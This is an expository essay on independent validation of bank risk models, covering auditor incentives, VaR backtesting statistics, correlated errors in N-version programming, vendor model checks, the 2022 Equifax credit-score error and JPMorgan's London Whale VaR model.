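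*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. For a random half, the regulator assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

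Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the regulator introduced them together. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging a credit model. Still, a bank could apply the lesson by having someone outside the business unit choose the validator and having a second validator redo a random sample of the work. A vendor that picks and pays the firm that certifies its model has much the same arrangement as Gujarati factories had with their auditors before the experiment.

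A validator can also depend on the developer for information. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016), in *Regulating a Model*, studied a bank that can build several models and choose which ones to show its regulator. They give an example in which requiring the bank to show all of its models makes things worse. The bank can invest $1 in a project whose prospects depend on which of four equally likely states occurs. The bank's shareholders want to invest in some states where the project loses money on average, because part of the loss would fall on the bank's lenders.

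| State | Chance of success | Project's net value | Gain to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | $0.60 | $0.60 |

A detailed model would identify the exact state, and a rough one would show only whether it is state 1. Suppose the regulator sees every model the bank builds. With the detailed model, the regulator allows the project only in state 4, and shareholders expect a quarter of $0.60, or $0.15. With only the rough model, the regulator allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because it makes money on average across them, and shareholders expect $0.185. So the bank builds only the rough model, and the project's expected net value is $0.05. If the regulator promises not to look for a second model, the bank builds both, shows the regulator the rough one and uses the detailed one to avoid state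 3. The expected net value rises to $0.10.

Leitner and Yilmaz found that full monitoring is still best when the bank gains so much from good information that it will produce it anyway, or so little that only very light monitoring would persuade it to. The same problem can arise inside a bank. A developer who knows that the validator will read every test may decide not to run the ones that might make the model look bad. The validator can run those tests independently, but that takes time and access to the data and code.

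### What a year of trading results can prove

Suppose that the validator has no conflict of interest and can see everything. The data may still be too thin to settle whether the model is right. Take a value-at-risk (VaR) model that should cover losses on 99% of days, and a validator who counts breaches (losses above VaR) over a year of 250 trading days. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k breaches is

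P(k) = [250! / (k! × (250 − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k)

where q is the true chance of a breach on any one day. For a correct model q is 0.01. The chances of zero to four breaches then add up to 89.2%, so a correct model shows five or more breaches 10.8% of the time. If the model really covers only 98% of days, q is 0.02, and it shows four or fewer breaches 43.9% of the time.

Both figures appear in the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from an international group of bank supervisors. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision has since replaced that document, but the probabilities follow from the formula and have not changed. A validator who wants fewer false alarms can wait for more breaches before rejecting a model, at the price of accepting more bad ones:

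| Validator rejects the model at | Chance of rejecting a correct model | Chance of accepting a 98% model | Chance of accepting a 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more breaches | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 or more breaches | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 or more breaches | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Losses exceed VaR on twice as many days if a model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 98% model's VaR is about 12% too low, for example $8.8 million instead of $10 million. The gap is larger if extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies, as they often are in markets.

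A pass is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct. Suppose a validator starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be correct or to have only 98% coverage. If there are four or fewer breaches in the year, the probability that it has 98% coverage falls only from 50% to 33%. If there are five or more, that probability rises to 84%.

Independence doesn't improve these odds, because the same 250 days give the same number of breaches whoever counts them. More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a validator who rejects at 15 or more breaches would wrongly reject a correct model about 8% of the time and accept a 98% model about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days is four years, during which the bank will probably have changed both its portfolio and the model. Testing a lower level of coverage, such as 95%, produces more breaches but provides less evidence about the extreme losses that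 matter most. Credit models are even harder to test, because a model of one-year default rates gets only one new result a year for each group of borrowers.

A separate validator is more useful in deciding what a doubtful result means. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision treated zero to four breaches as a green zone, five to nine as yellow and ten or more as red. In the yellow zone, it wanted banks to hold more capital unless they could show that the model was sound. A bank could attribute the breaches to bad luck or unusual market moves, but the cause could also be an overseas office misreporting its positions or a mistake in the volatility calculation. The developer would naturally prefer to blame bad luck, whereas a validator with access to the code can look for the mistake and repeat the test for each trading desk to see where the breaches come from.

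The person who designs the test can also influence the result. If the bank counts fees in its daily trading result, the extra income can hide losses that would have exceeded VaR. The assumption that days are independent fails when markets change suddenly. Ten breaches in a month may all have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence against the model than ten separate ones spread over the year.

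### When the checker makes the same mistake

A validator adds most when their mistakes differ from the developer's. Let p be the chance that the developer gets something wrong, and also the chance that the validator does. Let r be the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they are always wrong together. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance that the developer and the validator are both wrong by coincidence. The second is the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation, r, times the variance, p(1 − p). If p is 5%, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases when r is 0 and in about 2.6% when r is 0.5. In 1,000 modeling decisions, the developer would make 50 errors, and the validator would miss two or three of them when r is 0 and 26 when r is 0.5.

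A bank may therefore do better with a less skilled validator who thinks differently from the developer. If a validator misses 20% of all faults, but independently of the developer, both are wrong in 1% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the more skilled validator whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's. But this comparison depends on a guess at the correlation, because banks rarely have the data to estimate it.

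A developer's and a validator's errors can be correlated even if the two never talk to each other. Suppose that one modeling decision in ten is hard, and that the developer and validator, working separately, each get half of the hard ones wrong and all of the easy ones right. Each is wrong 5% of the time. Both are wrong in a quarter of the hard cases, or 2.5% of all cases, so the correlation r is about 0.47. Separate reporting lines would not change this, because the correlation comes from some decisions being harder than others.

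The OCC was more optimistic in 2000. For models with simple code, such as those in spreadsheets, it suggested that someone independently build an identical model and compare the results. If the results matched precisely, the OCC thought it "usually highly unlikely" that both models contained exactly the same errors. This claim was about code and arithmetic, and the OCC asked for separate reviews of the theory and the data. The claim is plausible within those limits, because two people who each mistype a formula will seldom get the same wrong number.

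### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Computer scientists had already tested a similar assumption about N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most versions give. Engineers had adopted the idea for aircraft controls and railway signals, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes a revival now that language models make extra versions easy to produce. The method delivers its full benefit only if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

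Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all to the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, producing 241 true-or-false results. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

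Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, whereas their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. The correlation between these two programs' errors was about 0.59, though many other pairs never failed together.

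Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Faults confined to one program included slips such as forgetting to assign a value. The shared faults they describe were mistakes of understanding. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers at the limited precision the programs used. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several shared faults.

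The sharpest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked without a proper development process, that 200 test cases were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

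Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not show whether failures are independent. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, which makes it hard to attribute their results to careless work. The results of a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, were also inconsistent with independence.

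Another objection matters more for model validation. One critic argued that two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, so comparing them would expose the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that they had repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results and got the same outcome. Each result was either true or false, so programs that got the same one wrong must have given the same answer.

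The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. Knight and Leveson claimed no more than that, and they accepted that the result might not extend to other programs. Separate versions also helped a great deal in their data. A single program failed in 0.07% of cases on average, and a vote among three failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, the three-program system would have failed in roughly one case in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have understated its failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

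This is a reason to limit the OCC's claim to the kind of error it had in mind. Rebuilding a bank's model should catch most typing and coding mistakes, because the second person is unlikely to repeat them. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the statistics, because the validator may well have learned from the same textbook. The students also worked from a specification that others had already corrected in an earlier experiment. A validator who rebuilds a model from the developer's documentation has no such advantage and will copy any error in it.

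More testing may not solve the problem either. In a later comparison of eight programs that Knight and Leveson cite, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In 1986 they had also noted that hardware engineers deliberately look for ways in which several components could fail together, and change the design. A bank could do something similar by listing the data, software and assumptions that the developer and validator share, then changing the ones that matter most. If a mortgage model was built on data from years of rising house prices, a validator with loan records from a slump would probably find more faults than one with the developer's records.

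## Validating a vendor model whose workings are hidden

A bank that buys a model usually gets a manual, a contract, and either an interface or a stream of results. The vendor hides the rest, so the bank's validators mostly test the model by comparing its inputs with its outputs.

### What supervisors have asked of banks that buy models

In 2000 the OCC described buying a model as a trade-off between convenience and transparency. It said some bankers were wrong to think that nobody needed to check a vendor model's code because a product with many paying customers had "met the market test". It reported that banks with good validation procedures often found material processing errors in vendor models, but it gave no count and named no products, so it is hard to know how often. Its argument for checking the code is still sound, because customers learn whether a product is cheap and convenient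 long before they learn whether its estimates are right.

The OCC wanted banks to find out how vendors had built and validated their models, as far as trade secrets allowed. It also advised them to consider how easy errors would be to correct. A bank can fix its own model within days, but a fix to a vendor's model may have to wait for the next release.

Under the 2011 guidance, in the version that the FDIC adopted, banks were to require more from vendors, including evidence of how the model was developed, test results, and a clear account of where its use might be problematic. They were also to expect vendors to keep monitoring the model and share the results with clients. Each bank had to validate its own use of the product against its own outcomes and justify any settings it had customized. Supervisors accepted that banks, which often could not see the code, might rely more on sensitivity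 analysis and benchmarking. They wanted banks to keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as possible and to have a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it.

The vendor section of the guidance that the FDIC and the other two agencies issued in 2026 is about half as long as the earlier one. Sound practice still includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, monitoring it, and comparing its output with outcomes. The agencies dropped the contingency plan and the list of what a vendor should supply. A well-run bank will ask for those items anyway, but a small bank has little bargaining power with a large vendor and can no longer cite the agencies' list when the vendor refuses.

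### What the vendor's documents can establish

Validators normally start with the manual and the vendor's test results, which are good for finding misuse. For example, they may well learn from the manual that the vendor built the model on borrowers with strong credit histories, when the bank lends to people with weak ones, or that the model predicts defaults over two years, when the bank needs a one-year figure.

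A manual describes the model the vendor meant to build, which may differ from the one the vendor runs. RiskSpan, a company that validates models for banks, reports that vendors' manuals may be vague or incomplete, and that vendors often justify this as protecting intellectual property. Vendors may not share detailed test results, and validators often cannot assess the data behind the model. RiskSpan earns money from this difficulty, but its account is plausible because vendors have a strong incentive to reveal as little as their customers will accept.

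A vendor's test results may be biased because the vendor designs the tests and has an interest in the outcome. A validator can ask which loans and years the tests covered, which version of the model the vendor tested, and how many other tests it ran but did not report.

Lacking access to the code may matter less than it seems. In slides for a workshop on credit models, the OCC (2006) advised that inspecting the code of a complex model "probably won't work", even when the bank owns it. It recommended comparing the model with other models and comparing its forecasts with actual results, both of which a bank can also do with a vendor model. Lack of access matters more after a test fails, because the validator can't look for the cause in the code and has to ask the vendor and judge the answer.

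### Changing the inputs

If the vendor provides an interface, the validator can run sensitivity analysis without seeing the code. This can reveal an output that moves in the wrong direction, a large difference in output between two nearly identical borrowers, or an input that has no effect. For example, a manual may list the unemployment rate as an input, but the predicted default rate stays the same whatever unemployment rate the validator enters.

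The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a model has ten inputs and the validator tries five values of each. Changing one input at a time takes 41 runs, including the starting case, while trying every combination takes 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million. An automated test could do that for a fast model, but many vendors limit the number of runs or charge for each one, so the validator has to guess which combinations matter. It is sensible to start with borrowers who resemble the bank's own.

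Sensitivity analysis cannot show that the overall level of a model's predictions is right. A model that predicts a 2% default rate for borrowers who default 3% of the time may still respond sensibly to every input. A bank that buys finished credit scores also cannot use the method, because the credit bureau holds the inputs and the bank cannot change them.

For a model that follows documented rules, validators can go further and redo the calculation by hand. RiskSpan does this for a sample of customers or alerts when it validates anti-money-laundering software. A mismatch shows that the software differs from its documentation, but the check doesn't test whether the rules catch any money launderers.

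### Counting defaults

Outcomes analysis needs nothing from the vendor except its predictions, which makes it the validator's most independent evidence. Suppose a vendor's credit model predicts that 2% of a bank's borrowers will default within a year. The bank has 2,000 such loans, so it expects 40 defaults, and it counts 58. If defaults are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

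√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 6.3

where n is the number of loans and p is the predicted default rate. The excess of 18 defaults is about 2.9 standard errors. A correct model would produce 58 or more defaults in only about one year in 250, so the validator should treat the result as a warning.

A smaller bank uses the same model on 200 loans. It expects four defaults and counts six. Its default rate of 3% is slightly worse than the larger bank's 2.9%, but the standard error is 2.0 defaults, so the excess is only about one standard error. If the model were correct, six or more defaults would occur 21% of the time, so the smaller bank has learned almost nothing about the model's accuracy.

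That probability falls below 1% only when the small bank has at least ten defaults, a rate of 5%. If the true default rate is 3%, the small bank will see ten or more defaults in only about 8% of years. The larger bank, using the same 1% standard, would detect the problem about 72% of the time. Small banks often buy models because they have too few defaults to build their own, and that shortage also makes them the least able to check the models they buy.

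These figures assume independent defaults, which is unrealistic in a recession. If ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the standard error becomes

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

A tiny correlation makes a large difference, because 2,000 loans form almost two million pairs. The table shows the size of each bank's excess, in standard errors, for three illustrative correlations:

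| Correlation between defaults (ρ) | 58 defaults on 2,000 loans, 40 expected | 6 defaults on 200 loans, 4 expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the correlation between defaults is 0.005, the larger bank's result is no longer a warning. More loans would hardly help, because the standard error of the default rate would stay at or above about one percentage point however many loans the bank had. It would help to have results from more years and to find out whether other lenders' defaults also rose. If they did, the economy is a more likely explanation than a fault specific to this model, although a bank may reasonably expect its model to allow for the economy.

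A bank may have to wait several years to learn how well a model predicts defaults, so in 2011 supervisors suggested adding "early warning" measures that start soon after the bank adopts the model. For example, a lender could count how many borrowers miss one of their first three payments. Missed payments are more common than defaults and happen sooner, but a model can predict them badly and still predict defaults well.

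Default counts also leave out the applicants the bank turned away. If the vendor's model wrongly rates a group of reliable people as risky, the bank rejects them and never learns that they would have repaid. Some lenders could test for this by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise reject, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

When the count reveals a problem, the bank can ask the vendor for a correction and adjust the model's output in the meantime, which supervisors call an overlay. In the example, it might multiply every predicted default rate by 58/40, or 1.45. That would correct the average, but if all the extra defaults came from one type of loan, the bank would now overstate the risk of its other loans and still understate the risk of that one.

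### Comparing the model with another one

In 2000 the OCC thought a second model was most useful when it used the same inputs and theory as the first, because any difference in their results would then suggest a processing error. A validator can rarely match both when the first model is hidden, so some difference is normal and the validator has to judge whether it is too large.

Suppose the bank in the example buys a second vendor's model, which also predicts a 2% default rate, and both vendors built their models on records from the same credit bureau. If those records leave out a type of debt, both models will underestimate the risk of lending to borrowers who have a lot of it. The two predictions will agree because the vendors' data had the same gap. Developers and validators with the same training are prone to this kind of correlated error too.

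An example with invented probabilities shows how much shared data weakens the evidence from two models agreeing. A validator starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the first model is seriously wrong. If the first model is right, the second agrees with it 90% of the time. If the first is wrong and the second vendor used separate data, the second makes the same mistake 10% of the time, so agreement cuts the chance that the first model is wrong from 20% to under 3%. If the vendors share their data, the second model might repeat the mistake 80% of the time, and agreement cuts the chance only to 18%.

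Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. When two models built on the same data give different answers for the same borrower, the difference probably comes from the method or the code, which gives the validator something specific to ask each vendor about. If both models predict a 2% default rate but 2.9% of borrowers default, the bank should give the actual defaults more weight than the models' agreement.

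A bank can get a more independent comparison by building a challenger model from its own records, which may include information that a bureau lacks, such as borrowers' checking account balances. Suppose the two models agree on most borrowers, but the vendor's model gives 300 of them a 2% chance of default and the challenger gives them 5%. The vendor's model therefore implies six defaults and the challenger implies 15. After a year, 13 have defaulted. If defaults are independent, that result is about 20 times as likely under the challenger's prediction as under the vendor's.

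Testing where the models disagree therefore provides a lot of information from few loans, but the validator must choose the 300 borrowers before seeing who defaulted. The challenger must also be independent of the vendor model. If both use the same bureau score, an error in the score affects both. A bank with 200 loans and six defaults has too little data to build a useful challenger.

Validators should also consider who supplies the benchmark. RiskSpan compares clients' loan pricing models with its own commercial platform. The platform may be a good benchmark, but its owner has an interest in how it compares with a competitor's product.

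### Catching changes that nobody announced

A validation applies only to the version of the model that the validator tested. Banks can control changes to their own code, but with a vendor they depend on the contract and on what the vendor tells them. They can manage a vendor's deliberate changes, but not its accidental ones, by requiring notice of each new version, recording the version number with each result, and running the old and new versions side by side until there are enough outcomes to compare them.

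One partial remedy is a fixed set of test cases. The validator invents 500 borrowers, runs them through the model every night and compares the results with the previous night's. An unexplained difference means the vendor has changed something. Some results should change as the borrowers' accounts age, so the validator has to work out the expected results as well as look for sudden jumps. The method can catch an alteration within a day, but it cannot detect an error that was there from the start.

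A bureau might not let a lender submit invented borrowers. The lender can then only monitor real applicants' scores, for example by tracking the average score and the share of applicants below its cutoff. Both figures also change when different people apply, which makes small errors hard to see.

### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

The best-documented vendor error occurred at Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States. On March 17, 2022, the company changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores for lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) explains that some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Values that depend on the date could therefore be wrong. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) gives two examples, the age of a borrower's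 oldest account and the number of credit inquiries in the past month.

The server fed this incorrect data into scoring formulas, including FICO's. A validator who had studied the formulas line by line would have found nothing wrong with them. Equifax also sold the incorrect data directly to customers, and the CFPB noted that other companies' scores may have been wrong as a result. A lender that checked one score against another built on the same Equifax data could have found that they agreed even though both were wrong.

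Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more, a figure that probably includes scores that were too high. A credit industry source told National Mortgage Professional that about 12% of mortgage scores from the server were affected, most by 10 points or less. In a letter, three members of Congress cited a Wall Street Journal report that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, with an average swing of 8 points (U.S. Senate, 2022).

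Equifax says it found the error itself. It gave April 6 as the date of the fix, while the CFPB gives April 8. Russell's *Credit Rating Agency Pays $725K Penalty* dates the discovery to March, which would mean the company kept selling wrong scores for at least several days after finding the problem. Mortgage lenders first heard about it around May 20, according to National Mortgage Professional. But Equifax's chief executive said at a conference in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, so some of them probably knew by early May. Either way, lenders made decisions on applications for weeks without knowing that some of the scores were wrong.

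The mortgage company Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, was among those that learned of the error from the vendor, Equifax. Soon afterward, its *Selling Notice* (2022), dated June 1, reminded lenders that they had to correct wrong credit data in the loans they sold. The lenders were thus responsible for an error in code that they had no right to see. Orrick's *Fannie and Freddie release updated guidance on credit score coding glitch* (2022) reports that Fannie Mae later decided the underlying errors were not material under its rules.

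Routine monitoring would probably have missed the error, though some lenders may have noticed something odd and kept quiet. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 scores a week with a standard deviation of 100 points. Chance alone then changes the average by about 1.4 points from week to week. At the bank where 18% of scores were off by an average of 8 points, the error would have lowered the overall average by only 1.4 points even if every wrong score had been too low.

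A lender that also bought a score from another bureau for each applicant would have had a better chance of noticing the error. If the gap between an applicant's two scores has a standard deviation of 30 points, the average gap changes by only about 0.4 points from week to week, so a shift of 1.4 points would stand out. A lender that received both the credit report and the facts calculated from it could have run a cheaper check. Equifax said that the information in its reports was correct throughout, so the lender could have worked out the age of the oldest account from its opening date and compared it with the age Equifax supplied.

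Default counts would have been almost useless here because the error lasted only three weeks, most of the shifts were small, and it would have taken a year or more to see whether the predictions were off.

The CFPB found that Equifax had failed to use adequate procedures when updating its code. The CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, describes "test code" in a live scoring server. The $15 million penalty also covered failures in handling consumers' disputes. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. It also paid New York State $725,000.

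In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about four million people. A court gave preliminary approval on August 17 (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). The final hearing is set for January 22, 2027, according to Gibbs Mura, one of the plaintiffs' law firms (*Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Equifax had relied on antiquated systems and inadequate testing. Equifax denies breaking the law (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026).

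Even the list of people affected depends on the vendor. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers anyone whose reported score or data differed from the correct value according to Equifax's 2022 recalculation, which removed the error. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained documents, testimony and expert opinions, so outsiders have examined more of the evidence than any lender could have in 2022, though this took a lawsuit and four years.

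The CFPB's order also describes another Equifax coding mistake, which in March 2022 duplicated disputed debt-collection accounts in 46,400 consumer files, so that one debt could appear as two. Equifax fixed the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While doing so, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had generated since at least January 2020. The data were wrong, but the scoring code may have worked perfectly. A lender could have caught some of the duplicates with a filter that flagged identical accounts in the same file. In 2000 the OCC had called this kind of automatic check on inputs inexpensive and extremely effective.

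A vendor may itself rely on other vendors. According to the CFPB, Equifax bought bankruptcy records from another company and did not meaningfully audit, monitor or test them. A bank that validated its use of Equifax's data could easily have assumed that Equifax had checked the records.

### Many banks, one vendor

When many banks use the same vendor's model, the chance that a particular bank has a faulty model may not rise, but a fault affects all of them at once. If ten banks each build their own model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of a serious fault, there is about a 40% chance that at least one bank has a faulty model and practically no chance that all ten do. If the ten banks buy one model with the same 5% chance of a fault, the chance that any bank is affected falls to 5%, but a fault would affect all ten. This is probably worse for the banking system, since healthy banks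 can take over the business of one that fails, but ten banks in trouble cannot rescue one another. Borrowers may suffer as well. Someone whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, but this is unlikely to help if the second bank uses the same model.

Concentration has advantages. A vendor with many customers can afford more data and testing than any single customer could, and it can correct an error for all of them at once, as Equifax did in April 2022. Bank-built models are also less independent than the example assumes, because their developers read the same research and often use the same bureau data.

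Banks complained that they could not see how the Federal Reserve's stress-test models worked. The Fed argued that if it published every detail, banks might copy its models instead of thinking for themselves, and all of them would then miss the same risks. It has called this a "model monoculture." The counterargument is that secrecy also stops outsiders from challenging a model and finding its blind spots.

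Both arguments have some force for the Federal Reserve's own models. Keeping the details secret gives each bank a reason to build its own model. The first argument fails for a commercial vendor, which keeps its model secret but sells it to as many banks as it can. Banks then end up relying on the same model, and none of them can examine it properly.

Supervisors have mostly dealt with shared dependence on vendors one institution at a time, by asking each bank to consider what its own models have in common. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, went further in a 2022 bulletin quoted by RiskSpan. The agency expected the two companies to keep an inventory of the outside models, data, software and cloud providers they depend on, and to consider the risks these pose to the wider financial system. However, a bank can't tell from its own inventory how many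 of its competitors depend on the same products and providers.

A shared vendor could also make errors easier to find. If ten small banks like the one in the default example each had 200 loans, with four expected defaults and six actual ones, none would have reason to complain based on its own results. Together they would have 60 defaults against 40 expected, an excess of 3.2 standard errors if defaults are independent, which is a more reasonable assumption if the banks lend in different regions. The vendor could do this calculation if its clients reported their results, but each bank sees only its own defaults.

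## Bank losses in which models had been reviewed

Lenders that received wrong credit scores from Equifax could not see the code that produced them. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase, Silicon Valley Bank and National Australia Bank each ran the model that gave it misleading results, so people inside the bank could have examined everything. How much separate review helped them depends on whether a separate reviewer existed, what that reviewer saw and found, and whether anyone acted on the findings.

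### JPMorgan's new risk model

At the end of 2011, JPMorgan held about $400 billion more in deposits than it had lent out. Its Chief Investment Office invested the difference, mostly in high-quality bonds. The office's London team also traded credit default swaps, which work much like insurance against a borrower's default. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes the conflicting instructions this team received in December 2011. The bank's leaders wanted a smaller portfolio because new international rules would require more capital against it. They also wanted low trading costs and a continued chance of profit if companies unexpectedly went bankrupt. The senior trader, Bruno Iksil, proposed buying more protection on risky companies and paying for part of it by selling protection on safer ones. Instead of shrinking, the portfolio tripled from a net $51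 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

The growth soon raised value-at-risk (VaR). In January the Chief Investment Office exceeded its VaR limit on four consecutive days and pushed the whole bank over its limit as well. Under the bank's rules, a unit over a limit had to start cutting its positions at once unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception. But the unit was awaiting approval of a new VaR model that gave a lower figure.

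The developer was a mathematician in the London office. The bank's task force, which reported in January 2013, found that he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. He also reported to the trading side of the unit, and his model would help enforce its limits.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) includes staff emails from January 2012. In one, the writer hoped for quick approval of "Pat's model", which was in line with a VaR of about $70 million and, in the writer's view, explained the recent changes much better. In another, the writer advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". In a third, the writer estimated that the new method would lower the unit's VaR to about $76 million, from a reported figure above $115 million, and expected final approval the following Monday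 and no limit problem after that.

People in the unit therefore knew how approval would benefit them. But a new model can give a lower risk figure and still be more accurate, and the first email suggests that they may also have believed the old model overstated the risk.

### What the reviewers saw and let through

JPMorgan's Model Review Group was separate from the Chief Investment Office. It could see how the model worked, and it found the main weakness, which was that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data by hand from one to the next. The reviewers called this "error prone" but approved the model at the end of January, on condition that the office automate the calculation. The office never did, and according to the task force, neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers checked whether it had.

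The task force also found that the reviewers had concentrated on the method and on test results that the unit itself supplied, and had done little backtesting. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old model's because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. The task force saw some evidence that they had hurried because of the limit breach, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

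When the unit switched models on January 30, its reported VaR fell by about half. Part of the reduction may have been legitimate, but the spreadsheets also contained a mistake. As Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports, an error in a formula lowered the VaR. The model had to measure how much certain market rates had moved, relative to their level. The developer meant to calculate

Relative change = (new rate − old rate) / [(new rate + old rate) / 2]

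The spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average:

Relative change = (new rate − old rate) / (new rate + old rate)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct answer is 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gives 4.8%. The result is always exactly half of what it should be, so the model understated the volatility of these rates by half. The unit's total VaR was halved too, but that drop also reflected the change of method and included other positions.

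Recalculating one line by hand could have revealed the error. It is unclear whether the reviewers missed it, because the task force could not establish when it entered the spreadsheet. Staff often changed formulas and code with few controls, so the error may have appeared after the approval. In that case, the reviewers had correctly identified the danger but could not have known when the error occurred. The bank found the error only after deciding in May to return to the old model.

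Comparing daily losses with VaR, known as backtesting, might have exposed the problem sooner. If results follow a normal distribution and a 95% VaR is half of what it should be, losses exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over the roughly 39 trading days between January 30 and March 23, that means about eight breaches instead of two. But the traders were also misreporting their losses. Banks commonly value such contracts at the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices. A junior trader was using whichever end of that range made the portfolio look better. Because the reported losses were too small, the model might well have passed a backtest even though its VaR was too low.

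A second set of independent reviewers was supposed to catch this. Zeissler and colleagues note that the unit's valuation control group and the bank's controller both reviewed the traders' prices, and neither objected. The bank later cut its reported revenue for the first quarter of 2012 by $660 million. The price reviewers arguably did worse than the model reviewers, who at least wrote down the weakness they had found.

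### How much the model contributed to the loss

The head of the Chief Investment Office, Ina Drew, ordered the team to stop trading on March 23, a day after the portfolio breached a separate limit on how much its value could change if the market price of credit protection rose by a tenth. Two weeks later the press reported on a mysterious trader called the "London Whale". On April 13 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed the matter as a "tempest in a teapot", when the strategy had already lost more than $1 billion. The losses continued while the bank unwound its positions, partly because other investors knew what it held and traded against it. Total losses reached $6.2 billion by December.

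It is hard to say how much of this a better review would have prevented. With the old VaR model still in place, the unit would have had to reduce its positions or ask senior managers for an exception every time it broke the limit. Either would have drawn attention to a portfolio that was still growing. But the team and its managers disregarded several other risk measures in the same quarter, so they might have found a way around this one too. The strategy was bad however the bank measured its risk. The faulty model probably increased the loss by removing an obstacle while the positions tripled.

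Other checks inside the unit were weak. Its risk committee seldom met, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. Its chief risk officer was new and still learning the job as the positions grew. JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio. An internal audit report among the Senate exhibits described the unit's credit trading as "proprietary position strategies", meaning bets with the bank's own money, but in April 2012 bank officials were still telling the public that the trades were hedges.

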